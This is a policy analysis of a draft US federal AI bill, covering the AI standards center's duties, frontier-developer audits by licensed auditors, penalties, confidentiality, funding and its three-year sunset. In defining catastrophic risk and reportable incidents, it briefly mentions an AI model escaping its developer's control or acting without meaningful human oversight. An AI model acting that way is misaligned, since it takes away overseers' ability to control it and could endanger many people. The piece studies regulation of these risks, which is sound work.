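The suggested fields are closer to a product label than to a safety report. They leave out the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, although NIST could add them. Section 111 would require frontier developers to publish a report with some of the same details, including the release date and supported languages, but section 123 doesn't connect the template to those reports. Using one form for both would save developers some work.

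Under section 311, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would also consult the Center on grants to maintainers of critical open-source software and on which software counts as critical.

### Who would lead on international standards?

Section 411 would have the Energy Secretary and NIST's director jointly coordinate federal agencies' work on international technical standards for AI. They would seek coalitions with like-minded governments to promote standards that companies develop, encourage international bodies to adopt American ones, and argue for approaches to AI governance that favor innovation. Partner countries would need advanced science and technology, as well as adequate protection for intellectual property.

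China could not join unless the US Trade Representative found that it had met its commitments to the World Trade Organization. American companies could still take part in standards bodies that have Chinese members, because section 411 expressly leaves people and companies free to do so.

Duty (AA) would have the Center's director coordinate American participation in international forums on AI "standards, evaluations, and governance", in consultation with the Secretary of State. This duty largely overlaps with section 411, which also includes two of those three subjects.

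Some international work would fall to both the Center and the team of NIST and the Energy Department, even if the Center took the forums and the other two took the coalitions. For example, allied governments might meet to agree on how to test AI agents. The Center would coordinate American participation because the meeting would be an international forum on standards and evaluations. The Energy Secretary and NIST's director would lead because it would also be a coalition working on technical standards. The draft has no rule for deciding whose view prevails.

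The overlap seems to come from combining texts. Section 411 closely follows a section of the U.S. Senate bill, which gave the Center the smaller international role of working with counterpart institutions to make research and testing compatible. The draft kept that role as duty (M) and added the broader duty (AA).

If the Center stayed inside NIST, the director of NIST could settle disputes with the head of the Center. If it moved elsewhere in the Commerce Department, as Bullock expects, only the Commerce Secretary could. Commerce could not overrule the Energy Secretary in either case, so a serious disagreement would go to the White House.

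### Errors that affect the meaning

The draft's confusion between foreign adversaries and foreign competitors could affect which models duty (B) requires the Center to evaluate. The draft defines "foreign adversary" by reference to a defense procurement law that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but never uses that definition. It does not define "foreign competitor." A French AI company competes with American ones, but France is an ally. Duty (B) might require the Center to evaluate the French company's models if it covers foreign competitors, but not if it covers only foreign adversaries.

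Section 411 refers to "foreign adversaries" but doesn't define the term, and the definition in section 102 applies only to the subsection on the Center's duties.

Someone may have replaced "adversary" with "competitor" late in the drafting. Duty (H), on protecting the systems that train AI models, refers to foreign adversaries in the Senate bill but to a foreign competitor in the draft. Duty (E) calls for standards on "competitive robustness", which makes little sense there and should almost certainly be "adversarial robustness", a term the draft defines.

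Another error affects whom the director must consult about evaluations. The director would have to consult the White House science office, three cabinet departments and the intelligence agencies when developing evaluation methods, and again when conducting evaluations "under paragraph (1)(C)". But duty (C) is about international standards, and the evaluations are in duty (B). Read literally, the draft would let the director run the tests without consulting them. A court would probably recognize this as a mistake. Until one did, an intelligence agency could argue that the director had to consult it on a sensitive test, and the director could argue the opposite.

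The annual report requirement has a similar mistake. The report is supposed to cover strategic bottlenecks identified under duty (G), but that duty concerns red-teaming with allies, not bottlenecks. The closest match is duty (T), on weak points in the hardware supply chain. A report that covered only those weak points could leave out shortages of electricity or skilled workers.

These errors are easy to fix, and the House Science Committee text of June 22 corrects several of them. It uses "foreign adversary" in both the definition and the duties, provides for standards on plain "robustness", and requires the director to consult other agencies on all of the Center's duties. It also states that the Center belongs in NIST, though it allows the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move it.

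## Could the center make AI companies do anything?

Under the draft, the Center could require the largest AI companies to undergo regular audits by private firms that it licenses, and it could order extra audits. It could not fine a company, make it fix problems that auditors find, or stop it from releasing a model. The audit power would still be new, since the Center now relies on voluntary cooperation.

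Most of the Center's work would stay voluntary. Nobody would have to follow its guidelines and standards, and a company could still refuse to let the Center's staff test a model. Sections 111 and 112 contain the binding duties and divide the powers of a regulator among several officials.

| Power | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| Write rules on published safety plans and incident reports | Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Center's director |
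| Write audit rules; license and discipline auditors | Center's director |
| Receive incident and audit reports; order extra audits | Center's director |
| Sue for penalties and injunctions | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Approve a model before release | Nobody |

### Rules for frontier developers

Section 111 would apply to any frontier developer, meaning a company with more than $50 million in annual revenue that has trained a frontier model or started to. When the company released a new frontier model or substantially changed an old one, it would have to publish a report on the model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments. Large developers would also have to follow their published risk plans, which the draft calls "frontier AI frameworks."

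The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must happen in one of three ways. The model could give someone help, of a kind not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user. Harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice would not count, no matter how many people were hurt.

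Developers would report "critical safety incidents" to the Center: theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), loss of control of a model, or a failure of its safeguards. State laws in California, New York and Illinois impose similar duties, but the draft doesn't require that an incident cause actual harm, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, so the theft of a model that nobody had yet misused would count. The director would also set up a confidential channel for large developers to report catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but the draft doesn't say they have to use it.

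The Commerce Secretary's rules could set a minimum quality for what developers publish. Bullock considers this a major advantage over California's law, under which Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory description of its practices. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the secretary could also update "key statutory definitions", but the draft's text is narrower, letting the secretary set criteria for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger a duty. Only Congress could change who counts as a frontier developer, although the director would have to recommend updates every year.

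### One audit cycle

Section 112 would give each large frontier developer a year from the law's passage to retain a licensed IVO, with audits every six months after that. To get a license, an applicant would send the director a plan describing its tests, how it would check that developers had fixed problems, and how it would keep its methods current. The director would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models the applicant audited.

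The draft defines that phrase as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor might have to weigh a model's value to medical research against the chance that someone will use it to make a pathogen, but the draft gives no method for doing so.

Establishing the Center and appointing a director could take five months, which would leave only seven to write the licensing rules, take public comments and approve the first auditors. The draft makes no allowance for a developer that can't find a licensed IVO in time.

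Suppose that an IVO finishes an audit of a large developer on March 1.

1. During the audit, the developer has to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It can impose narrow security and confidentiality rules, but the IVO has to disclose any material limits on its access.
2. The IVO sends the director a report on whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, and whether its safeguards are adequate. The report recommends any corrective actions, and the lead auditor signs it.
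3. By March 31, the developer sends the director its reply, which lists what it has done or plans to do. The reply includes the IVO's signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. Within another 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has actually done, "if any".
4. On May 10, the IVO determines that a newly discovered capability invalidates one of its earlier findings. It has until May 17 to warn the director.
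5. If it sends the warning that day, the developer has until May 24 to respond, again with the IVO's opinion attached, and until June 7 to tell the IVO what it has done.
6. The next regular audit is due around September. The director can order one sooner to check the findings, see whether the developer made the fixes, or follow up on an incident.

An IVO may refer violations of section 112 to the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes these referrals as mandatory in matters involving imminent catastrophic risk, but the draft requires them only when that risk comes from the developer's failure to comply with section 112. Suppose a developer has hired its IVO, opened its records and filed every report on time, and the IVO then concludes that the developer's model could help someone release a pathogen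 next week. The developer has not broken section 112, so the IVO has no duty to refer the matter. The IVO would still have to warn the Center if this conclusion contradicted an earlier finding.

The clause on voluntary referrals is garbled. It lets an IVO refer a violation "on the Director's own initiative", but the drafters probably meant to give the director that power. Section 102 separately requires the director to refer matters to the attorney general, so the mistake may not matter much.

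In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the IVO idea, compares the audits to crash tests. IVOs could test models directly, since they would have access to a developer's systems. Section 112 would require them to judge the developer's safeguards, but it doesn't expressly require them to run their own tests. The director could add that requirement in the audit rules.

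### Penalties

The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A developer that went 30 days without a required auditor could owe $30 million, or 6% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold.

Commentators disagree about whether the draft's penalties are tougher than those in state law. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, says they would vastly expand companies' potential liability, because the state laws cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft may be less strict, since New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations and don't clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. The state maximum could be higher for a single false statement, but if a company refused to comply, the draft's daily penalties could soon exceed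 the state's, unless a state court also counted each day separately.

State attorneys general could bring their own cases. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says this means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait until the federal case ended. A federal administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and pursue it slowly.

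The penalties in section 112 also have gaps. They cover a developer that fails to retain an IVO, denies it access, doesn't file its reply to an audit, makes a material misstatement in that reply or doesn't keep records. They don't cover a developer that ignores the director's order for an extra audit or fails to answer an IVO's seven-day warning. Those two duties would matter most if a danger appeared suddenly. An attorney general could probably ask a court to order compliance, but that would take a lawsuit.

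### Could anyone make a developer fix a problem?

No clause in the draft requires a developer to carry out its auditor's recommendations. Bullock considers this a serious weakness, and reports that Trahan's office may be willing to fix it. (Bullock also says the Center could penalize developers for denying access to records, but the text leaves penalties to the attorneys general and the courts.)

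A fix could become binding indirectly. A large developer has to comply with its own framework, so any safeguard it added there would become enforceable. However, the developer could later remove the safeguard if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Commerce Secretary's rules could also include "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for managing catastrophic risk, which might support some minimum safeguards. The director's power to write audit rules is another possible route, but Bullock warns that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad grants of power this way.

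The draft allows injunctions to make developers comply with sections 111 and 112, but releasing a dangerous model doesn't by itself violate either section. Hadfield claims that an attorney general could ask a court to block a model's deployment if an IVO found it too dangerous to release, which is more than the draft allows. A court might delay a release if the developer had not published the required report, or if the developer's own framework said it would not release such a model, but a developer with a vaguer framework would be harder to stop.

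Zweifel-Keegan is therefore right that the draft gives no federal agency a veto over releases. The GW Regulatory Studies Center places the draft in the tradition of the Consumer Product Safety Act, but the commission that enforces that act can ban hazardous products and order recalls, and the Center could do neither. It could demand the audit report and supporting materials, but not access to a model for its own tests. Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act would make federal access to frontier models mandatory, though it wouldn't require approval before release either, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

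The government has other ways to block a model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and the company responded by cutting off all its customers. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Center seems to have tested the model days earlier but had little influence on the decision. Thomas (2026) recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations.

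Supporters of the draft cite this episode as a reason for Congress to set up a predictable process. But sections 111 and 112 would leave the export control powers in place, so a company could pass its audit and still have to withdraw its model.

### The confidentiality clause

A clause in section 102 meant to protect information that companies give the Center could undermine the enforcement of section 112. The clause covers anything that a "covered entity" provides under the Center's list of duties. That term includes companies and nonprofits that can develop or evaluate advanced AI, so it seems to cover both developers and IVOs. The Center couldn't publish the information without the entity's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it "to regulate an activity of such entity".

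This makes sense for voluntary testing. A company is more likely to share an unreleased model if the results can't be used against it. But the same list of duties has the Center review audits and refer matters arising from them to the attorney general. There are at least three ways to read the clause:

- **It covers audit reports too.** The Center receives them as part of its duties, so nobody could use them to regulate the developer. Prosecutors would need evidence from somewhere else, such as a whistleblower. This is the most literal reading, but it would make the Center's referrals almost useless.
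- **It covers only voluntary information.** Developers and IVOs submit audit reports because section 112 requires them to. Section 112 also has its own exemption for these reports from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records. That exemption would be unnecessary if section 102 already covered them.
- **It depends on who provided the information.** "Such entity" refers to the provider, so the government could use an IVO's report against a developer, but not the developer's own reply. It also couldn't use the IVO's report to discipline the IVO, which would make little sense.

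A court would probably choose the voluntary reading, because courts try not to interpret one part of a law in a way that defeats another. Under that reading, companies might put less in their incident reports, because Section 111 doesn't exempt them from the Freedom of Information Act. The reports would depend on that law's general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information.

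A problem with voluntary tests would also remain. Suppose the Center tested a model under an agreement with its developer and found that it could help someone make a nerve agent. The director might want to order an extra audit, but the developer could argue that this would use voluntary information to regulate the company. The sponsors could avoid the problem by stating that the clause doesn't limit the director's power to order audits.

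The public would learn little about individual audits under any interpretation of the draft. It could see developers' frameworks and model reports, with redactions, and the Center's periodic summaries of findings across companies. It might never learn that a particular company had done badly in an audit unless an attorney general sued.

### Immunity for auditors

If a model caused a catastrophe, the victims would have almost no way to sue the IVO that had audited the model. Section 112 would make licensed IVOs immune from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", and the victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the law and the Center's guidelines could not be found to have committed willful misconduct. The sponsors' section-by-section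 summary mentions the immunity but leaves out the exception.

The exception doesn't cover property damage. If a model shut down a power grid and caused $2 billion in damage but no injuries, the affected businesses could not sue the IVO even if it had deliberately ignored the danger. They could still sue the developer, because the draft preserves remedies under state common law.

The drafters took the definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other medical products in public health emergencies. They also seem to have copied some of that law's text by mistake, since a victim's complaint would have to describe misconduct relating to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim.

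The case for immunity is that an auditing firm may be far too small to pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Hadfield describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as small outfits that do the strongest independent testing. Without some protection, such groups might be unable to get insurance and might not apply for licenses.

The case against limiting auditors' liability is that the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to be careful. Bullock makes this point about Illinois's audit law, under which developers pay their own auditors. Auditors who want business have a reason to go easy on their clients, and Bullock expects that only the uncertain prospect of being sued would discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. The draft would also have developers hire their own auditors, but it would remove most of the threat of a lawsuit.

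In its place, the draft relies on licensing. The director would have to revoke an IVO's license if it lost its independence or if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. That could put a careless auditor out of business, but only if the director acted. Section 112 also forbids auditors from knowingly making misrepresentations, but its fines apply only to developers. Maldonado (2026), in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, supports licensed auditors but urges the sponsors to strengthen independent reviews. Narrowing the immunity so that it didn't protect reckless auditors would be one way to do that.

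### Should a standards agency be a regulator?

Companies can be open with NIST partly because it doesn't regulate them. Under the draft, the Center would keep asking companies for voluntary access to their models, but it would also oversee their auditors and refer violations to prosecutors. A developer might reasonably share less with an office that had those powers.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, wants to keep the Center's testing voluntary. It argues that companies already take part and that a later administration will use any point of regulatory control as a political tool. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also thinks the Center could be the basis for voluntary cooperation, and worries that licensing would lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. But it likes the use of private auditors, who could contradict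 a government that made up safety concerns to punish a company it disliked. The same government could revoke the auditors' licenses, though, which limits this protection.

Supporters of binding rules answer that companies can end voluntary cooperation whenever they want. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* uses this argument to support mandatory testing before release, which goes well beyond the draft. Trahan's office defends the use of private auditors by arguing that they are more agile than a federal regulator. Bullock supports involving the Center, arguing that regulatory expertise takes years to build and that the federal government will need it if AI becomes a serious threat to national security. Bullock concedes that the plan depends on the Commerce Department doing a decent job, and that Lutnick has generally seemed skeptical of AI safety concerns.

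The White House has also said that Congress should not create a new federal body to write AI rules, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. It said so in its policy framework, published less than three months before the draft. The Center already exists, so the sponsors could reply that it is not a new body, but it has never had the power to write binding rules.

Thomas suggests splitting the Center. Testing of unreleased models would move to a new supervisor outside NIST but still in the Commerce Department, while standards, international work and assessments of foreign adversaries' AI would stay in NIST. The supervisor would oversee an industry-funded body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. The split would protect NIST's reputation as a neutral standards agency, but it would do little for the trust that voluntary testing depends on, because companies would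 be giving their unreleased models directly to the supervisor.

A FINRA-style body would also have more power over companies than an IVO. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that the Constitution limits how much coercive power Congress can give private groups, and that such groups generally have to remain subordinate to public officials. The draft carries less constitutional risk because IVOs could report on developers but could not punish them or keep their models off the market.

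In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi (formerly NIST's chief AI adviser) and Duffy propose separating the work further. They want the institutions that define "safe" to be separate from those that evaluate models, with separate funding, and they would bar industry money from funding the definitions. The draft would instead have the Center write the audit rules, test models itself and collect fees from large developers.

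They also warn that the science of testing frontier models is too immature to support much confidence, so early evaluations should be treated as provisional. Section 112 is consistent with part of this advice, because it calls for ongoing monitoring and lets auditors withdraw earlier findings. The licensing test is harder to reconcile with it, because the director would have to find, before the first audit, that an auditor's methods were adequate to *ensure* acceptable safeguards against every category of catastrophic risk.

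## How much money, how many staff and how many years would the center get?

The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the Center and let it charge fees and pay technical experts far more than most federal employees earn. It doesn't set a staff size. The Center's legal authority would last three years, and setting up the new system would take most of the first year.

### Current funding

The draft would authorize funding for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The money would fund the Center's 27 duties and its work on incident reports and audits under sections 111 and 112.

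Accounts differ on how much the Center gets now. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan compares the $100 million with a "current $15M appropriation". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. FedScoop also reports $10 million, both for that year and for the two before it.

The appropriations law supports the lower figure. Its text, in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), provides about $1.25 billion for NIST's research and services, including $405 million for local projects that members of Congress chose, but has no line for the Center. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the law's accompanying explanatory statement as directing "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work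 and "up to" $10 million to work through the Center. NIST could therefore have spent less than $10 million through the Center.

The other $5 million came from a loan. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger Center, the Center also had $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends agencies money to improve their technology. Half the loan plus the appropriation makes $15 million. Trahan's office has roughly the right total, but a third of it was a loan, not an appropriation.

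The Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* describes the project as setting standards to help federal agencies deploy AI safely. So part of the Center's small budget was for the government's own use of AI. Because the loan covered only those two years, the Center would fall back to about $10 million without new money.

### The request for fiscal 2027

The president's budget for fiscal 2027 would raise the Center's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal (2026) in *NIST Budget Update*. IFP puts the request at $27 million. The difference seems to be inflation. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16.1 million to expand its AI work, with 34 new positions, and another $0.9 million to cover rising costs.

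The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the spending bill 32 to 28 on May 13 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratory programs $725 million, slightly less than the president requested. In mid-June, NIST still listed the House and Senate's work on the bill as in progress.

Even the full $28 million would be less than a third of what the draft authorizes, and the rest would be hard to find in NIST's budget. AI is the only program NIST's request would expand. The request would cut biotechnology by $20.4 million and cybersecurity and privacy by $4.5 million, although the Center needs expertise in both. A $100 million Center would use about 14% of the money requested for all NIST laboratory programs. Appropriators would have to raise NIST's total or make deeper cuts elsewhere.

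The administration could also expand the Center without the draft becoming law. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible, so NIST's leaders could move some of it to the Center, though that money would come from the same laboratories.

### How much does the Center need?

IFP estimates the Center would need $84 million a year to do all the work set out for it in the administration's AI Action Plan and Lutnick's 2025 announcement. A limited version that ran basic tests, with little capacity to work with industry or other countries, would cost $26 million. IFP worked out how many people each task would take, partly by talking to members of leading testing organizations, and assumed an average cost of about $350,000 per technical employee. The largest item is developing tests and standards, at $24.6 million.

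The estimate sets computing at only 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, which could be too low if the Center has to run many AI agents for days at a time. The estimate also leaves out the audit system in section 112. If IFP's figure is right, $100 million would leave $16 million for that system and for incident reports.

The sponsors don't claim that $100 million is exact. Obernolte proposed an amendment to put the same amount in a narrower bill on the Center, which would authorize $20 million a year, and then withdrew the amendment. According to Roll Call, he conceded that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations, including the software company Workday, asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and the Center without naming a figure.

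Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest foreign comparison. IFP considers $84 million a year to be on par with peer organizations. It also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its budget that the British government spends on its institute. Testing a model costs about the same in either country, so the larger figure is a poor guide to what the Center needs, but it does show how much higher a priority this work is in Britain.

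### Fees from auditors and developers

The draft contains two fee provisions. Section 112 requires the director to charge application and renewal fees that cover the cost of licensing IVOs. Section 102 lets the director charge both IVOs and large frontier developers for the costs of the Center's work. The director would have to set the section 102 fees through public rulemaking, and the fees could not exceed those costs.

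These costs include all 27 of the Center's duties, so a large American developer could have to pay for part of the Center's work on Chinese models, or for its list of occupations that need training. If ten developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $10 million, or 2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. The draft doesn't explain how the director should divide the costs, so smaller companies in this group would have good reason to ask for fees based on revenue.

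The section 102 fees would go into a new Treasury account, the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation Fund. The director could spend this money on the Center's duties in any year without an appropriation. Congress has more control over spending by the Patent and Trademark Office, another Commerce Department agency funded by fees. Under the fiscal 2026 law, fees are expected to cover that office's entire budget, according to the Congressional Record, but Congress still sets the budget each year and requires a spending plan for any fees collected above that amount.

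Fees would partly protect the Center if Congress or the White House tried to weaken it by cutting its budget. They would also give it a financial interest in the companies it oversees. If the director revoked an IVO's license, the Center would lose that IVO's fees. Developers could use the rulemaking to argue for lower fees, and therefore a smaller Center. But they couldn't stop paying because they disliked an audit, so mandatory fees are safer than voluntary contributions.

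Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose keeping industry money away from the people who define "safe." In a compromise based on that idea, developers' fees could pay for the audit system and appropriations for standards and evaluations. The draft doesn't separate the two.

The Center couldn't rely on fees at the start, because it would first need a director and a finished rule. Congress might later treat the fees as a reason to appropriate less. The draft sets no minimum appropriation, so the companies could end up paying for most of the Center.

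### Hiring and pay

$100 million would pay for about 220 people, and the $28 million request for about 60, based on IFP's average cost per employee and its allowances for overhead, contracts and computing. These are rough figures, and the Center would get fewer people for the same money if it used the draft's higher pay limits. For comparison, NIST's whole AI program has 93 positions in fiscal 2026.

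The draft would let the Commerce Secretary hire scientists, engineers and other professionals for the Center without following the usual federal rules on appointments, staff numbers, job classification and pay. Their basic pay could reach the Vice President's official salary, a little under $300,000 a year. The maximum on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, according to IFP.

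NIST already has a special power to hire up to 15 technical experts, and Section 102 would remove that limit. The change would mainly benefit NIST's laboratories, because the Center's own hiring power has no limit on numbers. Obernolte also tried to remove a cap on experts from the narrower bill, but he withdrew that amendment too, acknowledging that the right number wasn't yet clear.

Higher pay would help most in recruiting people who already want to work in government but can't afford the pay cut. It would still be less than AI companies offer, and researchers would also have to consider the Center's recent turnover and the law's expiration in three years.

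The exemption from hiring rules also has a drawback. Normal federal hiring is slow partly because it requires open competition, which makes it harder to give jobs to political allies. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Center's employees as well as its director, and could recruit either strong evaluators or friendly ones within weeks.

### The three-year limit

Section 5304, which contains the Center's duties, funding and hiring powers, would expire three years after the law passes. Subsection (i) sets this end date, which Representative Jay Obernolte's summary omits. Sections 111 and 112 and the bar on state laws would expire on the same day.

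Suppose the president signed the draft on January 1, 2027. The main dates would be:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2, 2027 | Deadline to establish the Center |
| June 2, 2027 | Deadline to appoint a director, if the Center opens on March 2 |
| June 30, 2027 | Deadline to open the channels for incident reports |
| January 1, 2028 | Large developers need published risk plans and a licensed IVO; the director's first reports to Congress are due |
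| July 1, 2028 | Second audit deadline |
| January 1, 2029 | Third audit deadline |
| July 1, 2029 | Fourth audit deadline |
| September 30, 2029 | The funding authorization ends |
| January 1, 2030 | Sections 5304, 111 and 112 expire |

A director appointed on the last possible day would have four weeks to open the reporting channels, possibly with little new money. Fiscal 2027 would already be three months old when the law passed, so Congress would have to add money partway through the year or wait for fiscal 2028, which starts on October 1, 2027. If Congress waited, the Center would write most of its audit rules on its existing budget, and only two of the three authorized years would be of much use.

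Four audit deadlines fall before the sunset. A fifth would fall on January 1, 2030, when section 112 would no longer apply. These deadlines are for retaining an IVO, and the draft doesn't set a date for finishing the audit. If each audit took the full six months, the fourth would end in the last days of 2029. The developer's reply would be due 30 days later, after the duty to send it had expired, so only three cycles would be complete. To complete the fourth, including the developer's account of what it had fixed, the IVO would have to finish by mid-November 2029.

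Congress would have even less evidence when it considered renewal. The director would have to report each year on how sections 111 and 112 are working, starting on January 1, 2028. The first report would be due on the same day as the first audit deadline, so it would probably cover no audits. The second, in January 2029, could cover two cycles at most. The third would be due on the day of the sunset. Unless Congress waited until the last few months, it would have to rely mainly on the 2029 report.

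Any delay would shorten the trial further, because the end date is fixed by when the law passed. If the director needed an extra six months to license the first IVOs, the trial would lose one of its four cycles.

### What would remain after the sunset

The Center wouldn't have to close in 2030, but a commerce secretary could close it or change its mission, as one can now. The director would lose the right to take part in White House discussions of AI policy, and the Center would lose its special pay and its fees. The draft doesn't specify what would happen to fee money left in the fund.

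A few changes would remain in law after the Center's section ends. The removal of NIST's limit of 15 experts would be permanent because it amends a different law. The definitions of interpretability and adversarial robustness would also remain.

Confidentiality is a harder problem because the exemptions that would keep the Center's information out of public records requests, in sections 5304 and 112, would both expire. A company that gave the Center test results in 2028 might have to rely in 2030 on the general exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information. Some companies might therefore share less from the beginning.

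Auditors would face a similar uncertainty. Suppose an IVO audited a model in 2029 and the model caused a catastrophe in 2031. The IVO's immunity from lawsuits would have expired in between, and a court would have to decide whether it still protected the IVO. An insurer would probably want an answer before insuring the IVO.

Section 112 requires developers and IVOs to keep audit reports for five years, but the section expires after three. Once it expires, they could discard reports less than two years old. Prosecutors could still sue over earlier violations, because a general federal law preserves penalties already incurred under a temporary statute, but they might have trouble finding the evidence.

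### Should the Center's statute expire?

Trahan's office defends a three-year sunset for the bar on state laws, arguing that it would force Congress to stay engaged as technology and case law change. The office doesn't make that argument for the Center, but the reasoning applies fairly well to the audits. Nobody has run a licensing system like this one, the science of testing is immature, and a threshold based on computing power could soon cover the wrong models. If the audits turned out to be expensive paperwork, they would end without a repeal. Some members of Congress might also vote for a temporary regulator but oppose a permanent one.

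The main argument against a sunset is that the audits would end if Congress did nothing. Opponents wouldn't need a majority to end them, only enough influence to block a renewal vote. Developers that disliked the rules could do the minimum and wait for them to expire. Firms thinking of becoming IVOs would have to hire staff and develop tests for a market that might last two years. Sunsets also create work for Congress. For example, section 301 of the draft would move the expiration of a 2015 cybersecurity law from 2025 to 2035.

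These objections are stronger for the Center than for the audits. The Center's evaluations and guidance are voluntary, so companies need less protection from a bad rule that never expires. Its work also depends on staff and on companies' trust, which take years to build. And a three-year statute does little to address Obernolte's complaint that administrations keep starting new agencies, since the question of whether to keep the Center would come up again within a single presidential term.

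The sponsors could let the Center outlast the audit rules by deleting subsection (i). The audit rules would still expire in 2030 because sections 111 and 112 have their own end dates, and the Center would keep its other duties.

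## What rules already govern federal agencies' use of AI?

Two statutes and several OMB memos govern how federal agencies use AI. The memos contain the most demanding rules. They require agencies to test AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, offer a way to appeal its decisions, and stop using it if it doesn't comply. A president could withdraw these rules without a vote in Congress. The statutes mainly require OMB to issue guidance and agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI, and the inventory requirement expires in February 2028. The Center helps with some testing during procurement but doesn't oversee agencies.

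### The two statutes

Both laws appear in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director*, a section about OMB. The AI in Government Act of 2020 gave OMB 270 days to send every agency a memo on AI. The memo had to inform agencies' policies on buying and using AI, recommend ways to remove barriers to its use, and identify best practices for preventing discrimination. After each memo or update, agencies have 180 days to publish either a plan for following it or a statement that they don't use AI and don't expect to.

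OMB issued the memo in March 2024, two and a half years after the September 2021 deadline. Agencies couldn't write their plans until then. The act set no penalty for being late.

OMB must also update the memo every two years for ten years. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the AI requirements that apply across the government, puts the last update in April 2037. OMB's guidance tells agencies to submit plans until 2036, probably because the two offices started counting from different memos.

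The same act created an AI Center of Excellence in the General Services Administration (GSA) to help agencies adopt AI. That provision expired on December 27, 2025.

The inventory requirement comes from the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, under which OMB must require each agency to keep a list of its current and planned uses of AI, share it with other agencies and, as far as practicable, publish it. The requirement began 60 days after the law passed and runs "continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". GAO dates the start to February 23, 2023, so the requirement ends in February 2028. If agencies keep publishing in January, the 2027 inventory will be the last one the statute requires.

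Inventories could continue after that because an executive order that Trump signed in December 2020 also requires them, but any president could revoke the order. The statute only requires an inventory to list the uses themselves, so all the questions about risk come from OMB.

The 2022 act also requires OMB to make sure AI contracts protect privacy and government data and address the security of AI systems against tampering. This requirement expires on December 23, 2027. The act does not apply to intelligence agencies, and it exempts the Defense Department from the inventory.

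### OMB's main memo

The main memo in force is M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which was issued on April 3, 2025 and replaced the Biden administration's March 2024 memo. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order did not by itself undo what agencies had done under it. A second order started a review of those policies, and M-25-21 was one of the results.

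The new memo puts more emphasis on adopting AI quickly. It required the two dozen or so largest agencies to publish strategies for removing barriers to AI use, which is close to the subject of the GAO report the draft would order. But it kept chief AI officers, inventories and minimum practices for risky uses, which were the three main parts of the Biden system.

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and its minimum practices don't apply to intelligence agencies. The Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory, but it must follow the minimum practices for its AI outside national security systems. National security agencies got a separate presidential memo in June 2026. According to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the memo calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and for protecting frontier models from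 foreign adversaries.

### Chief AI officers

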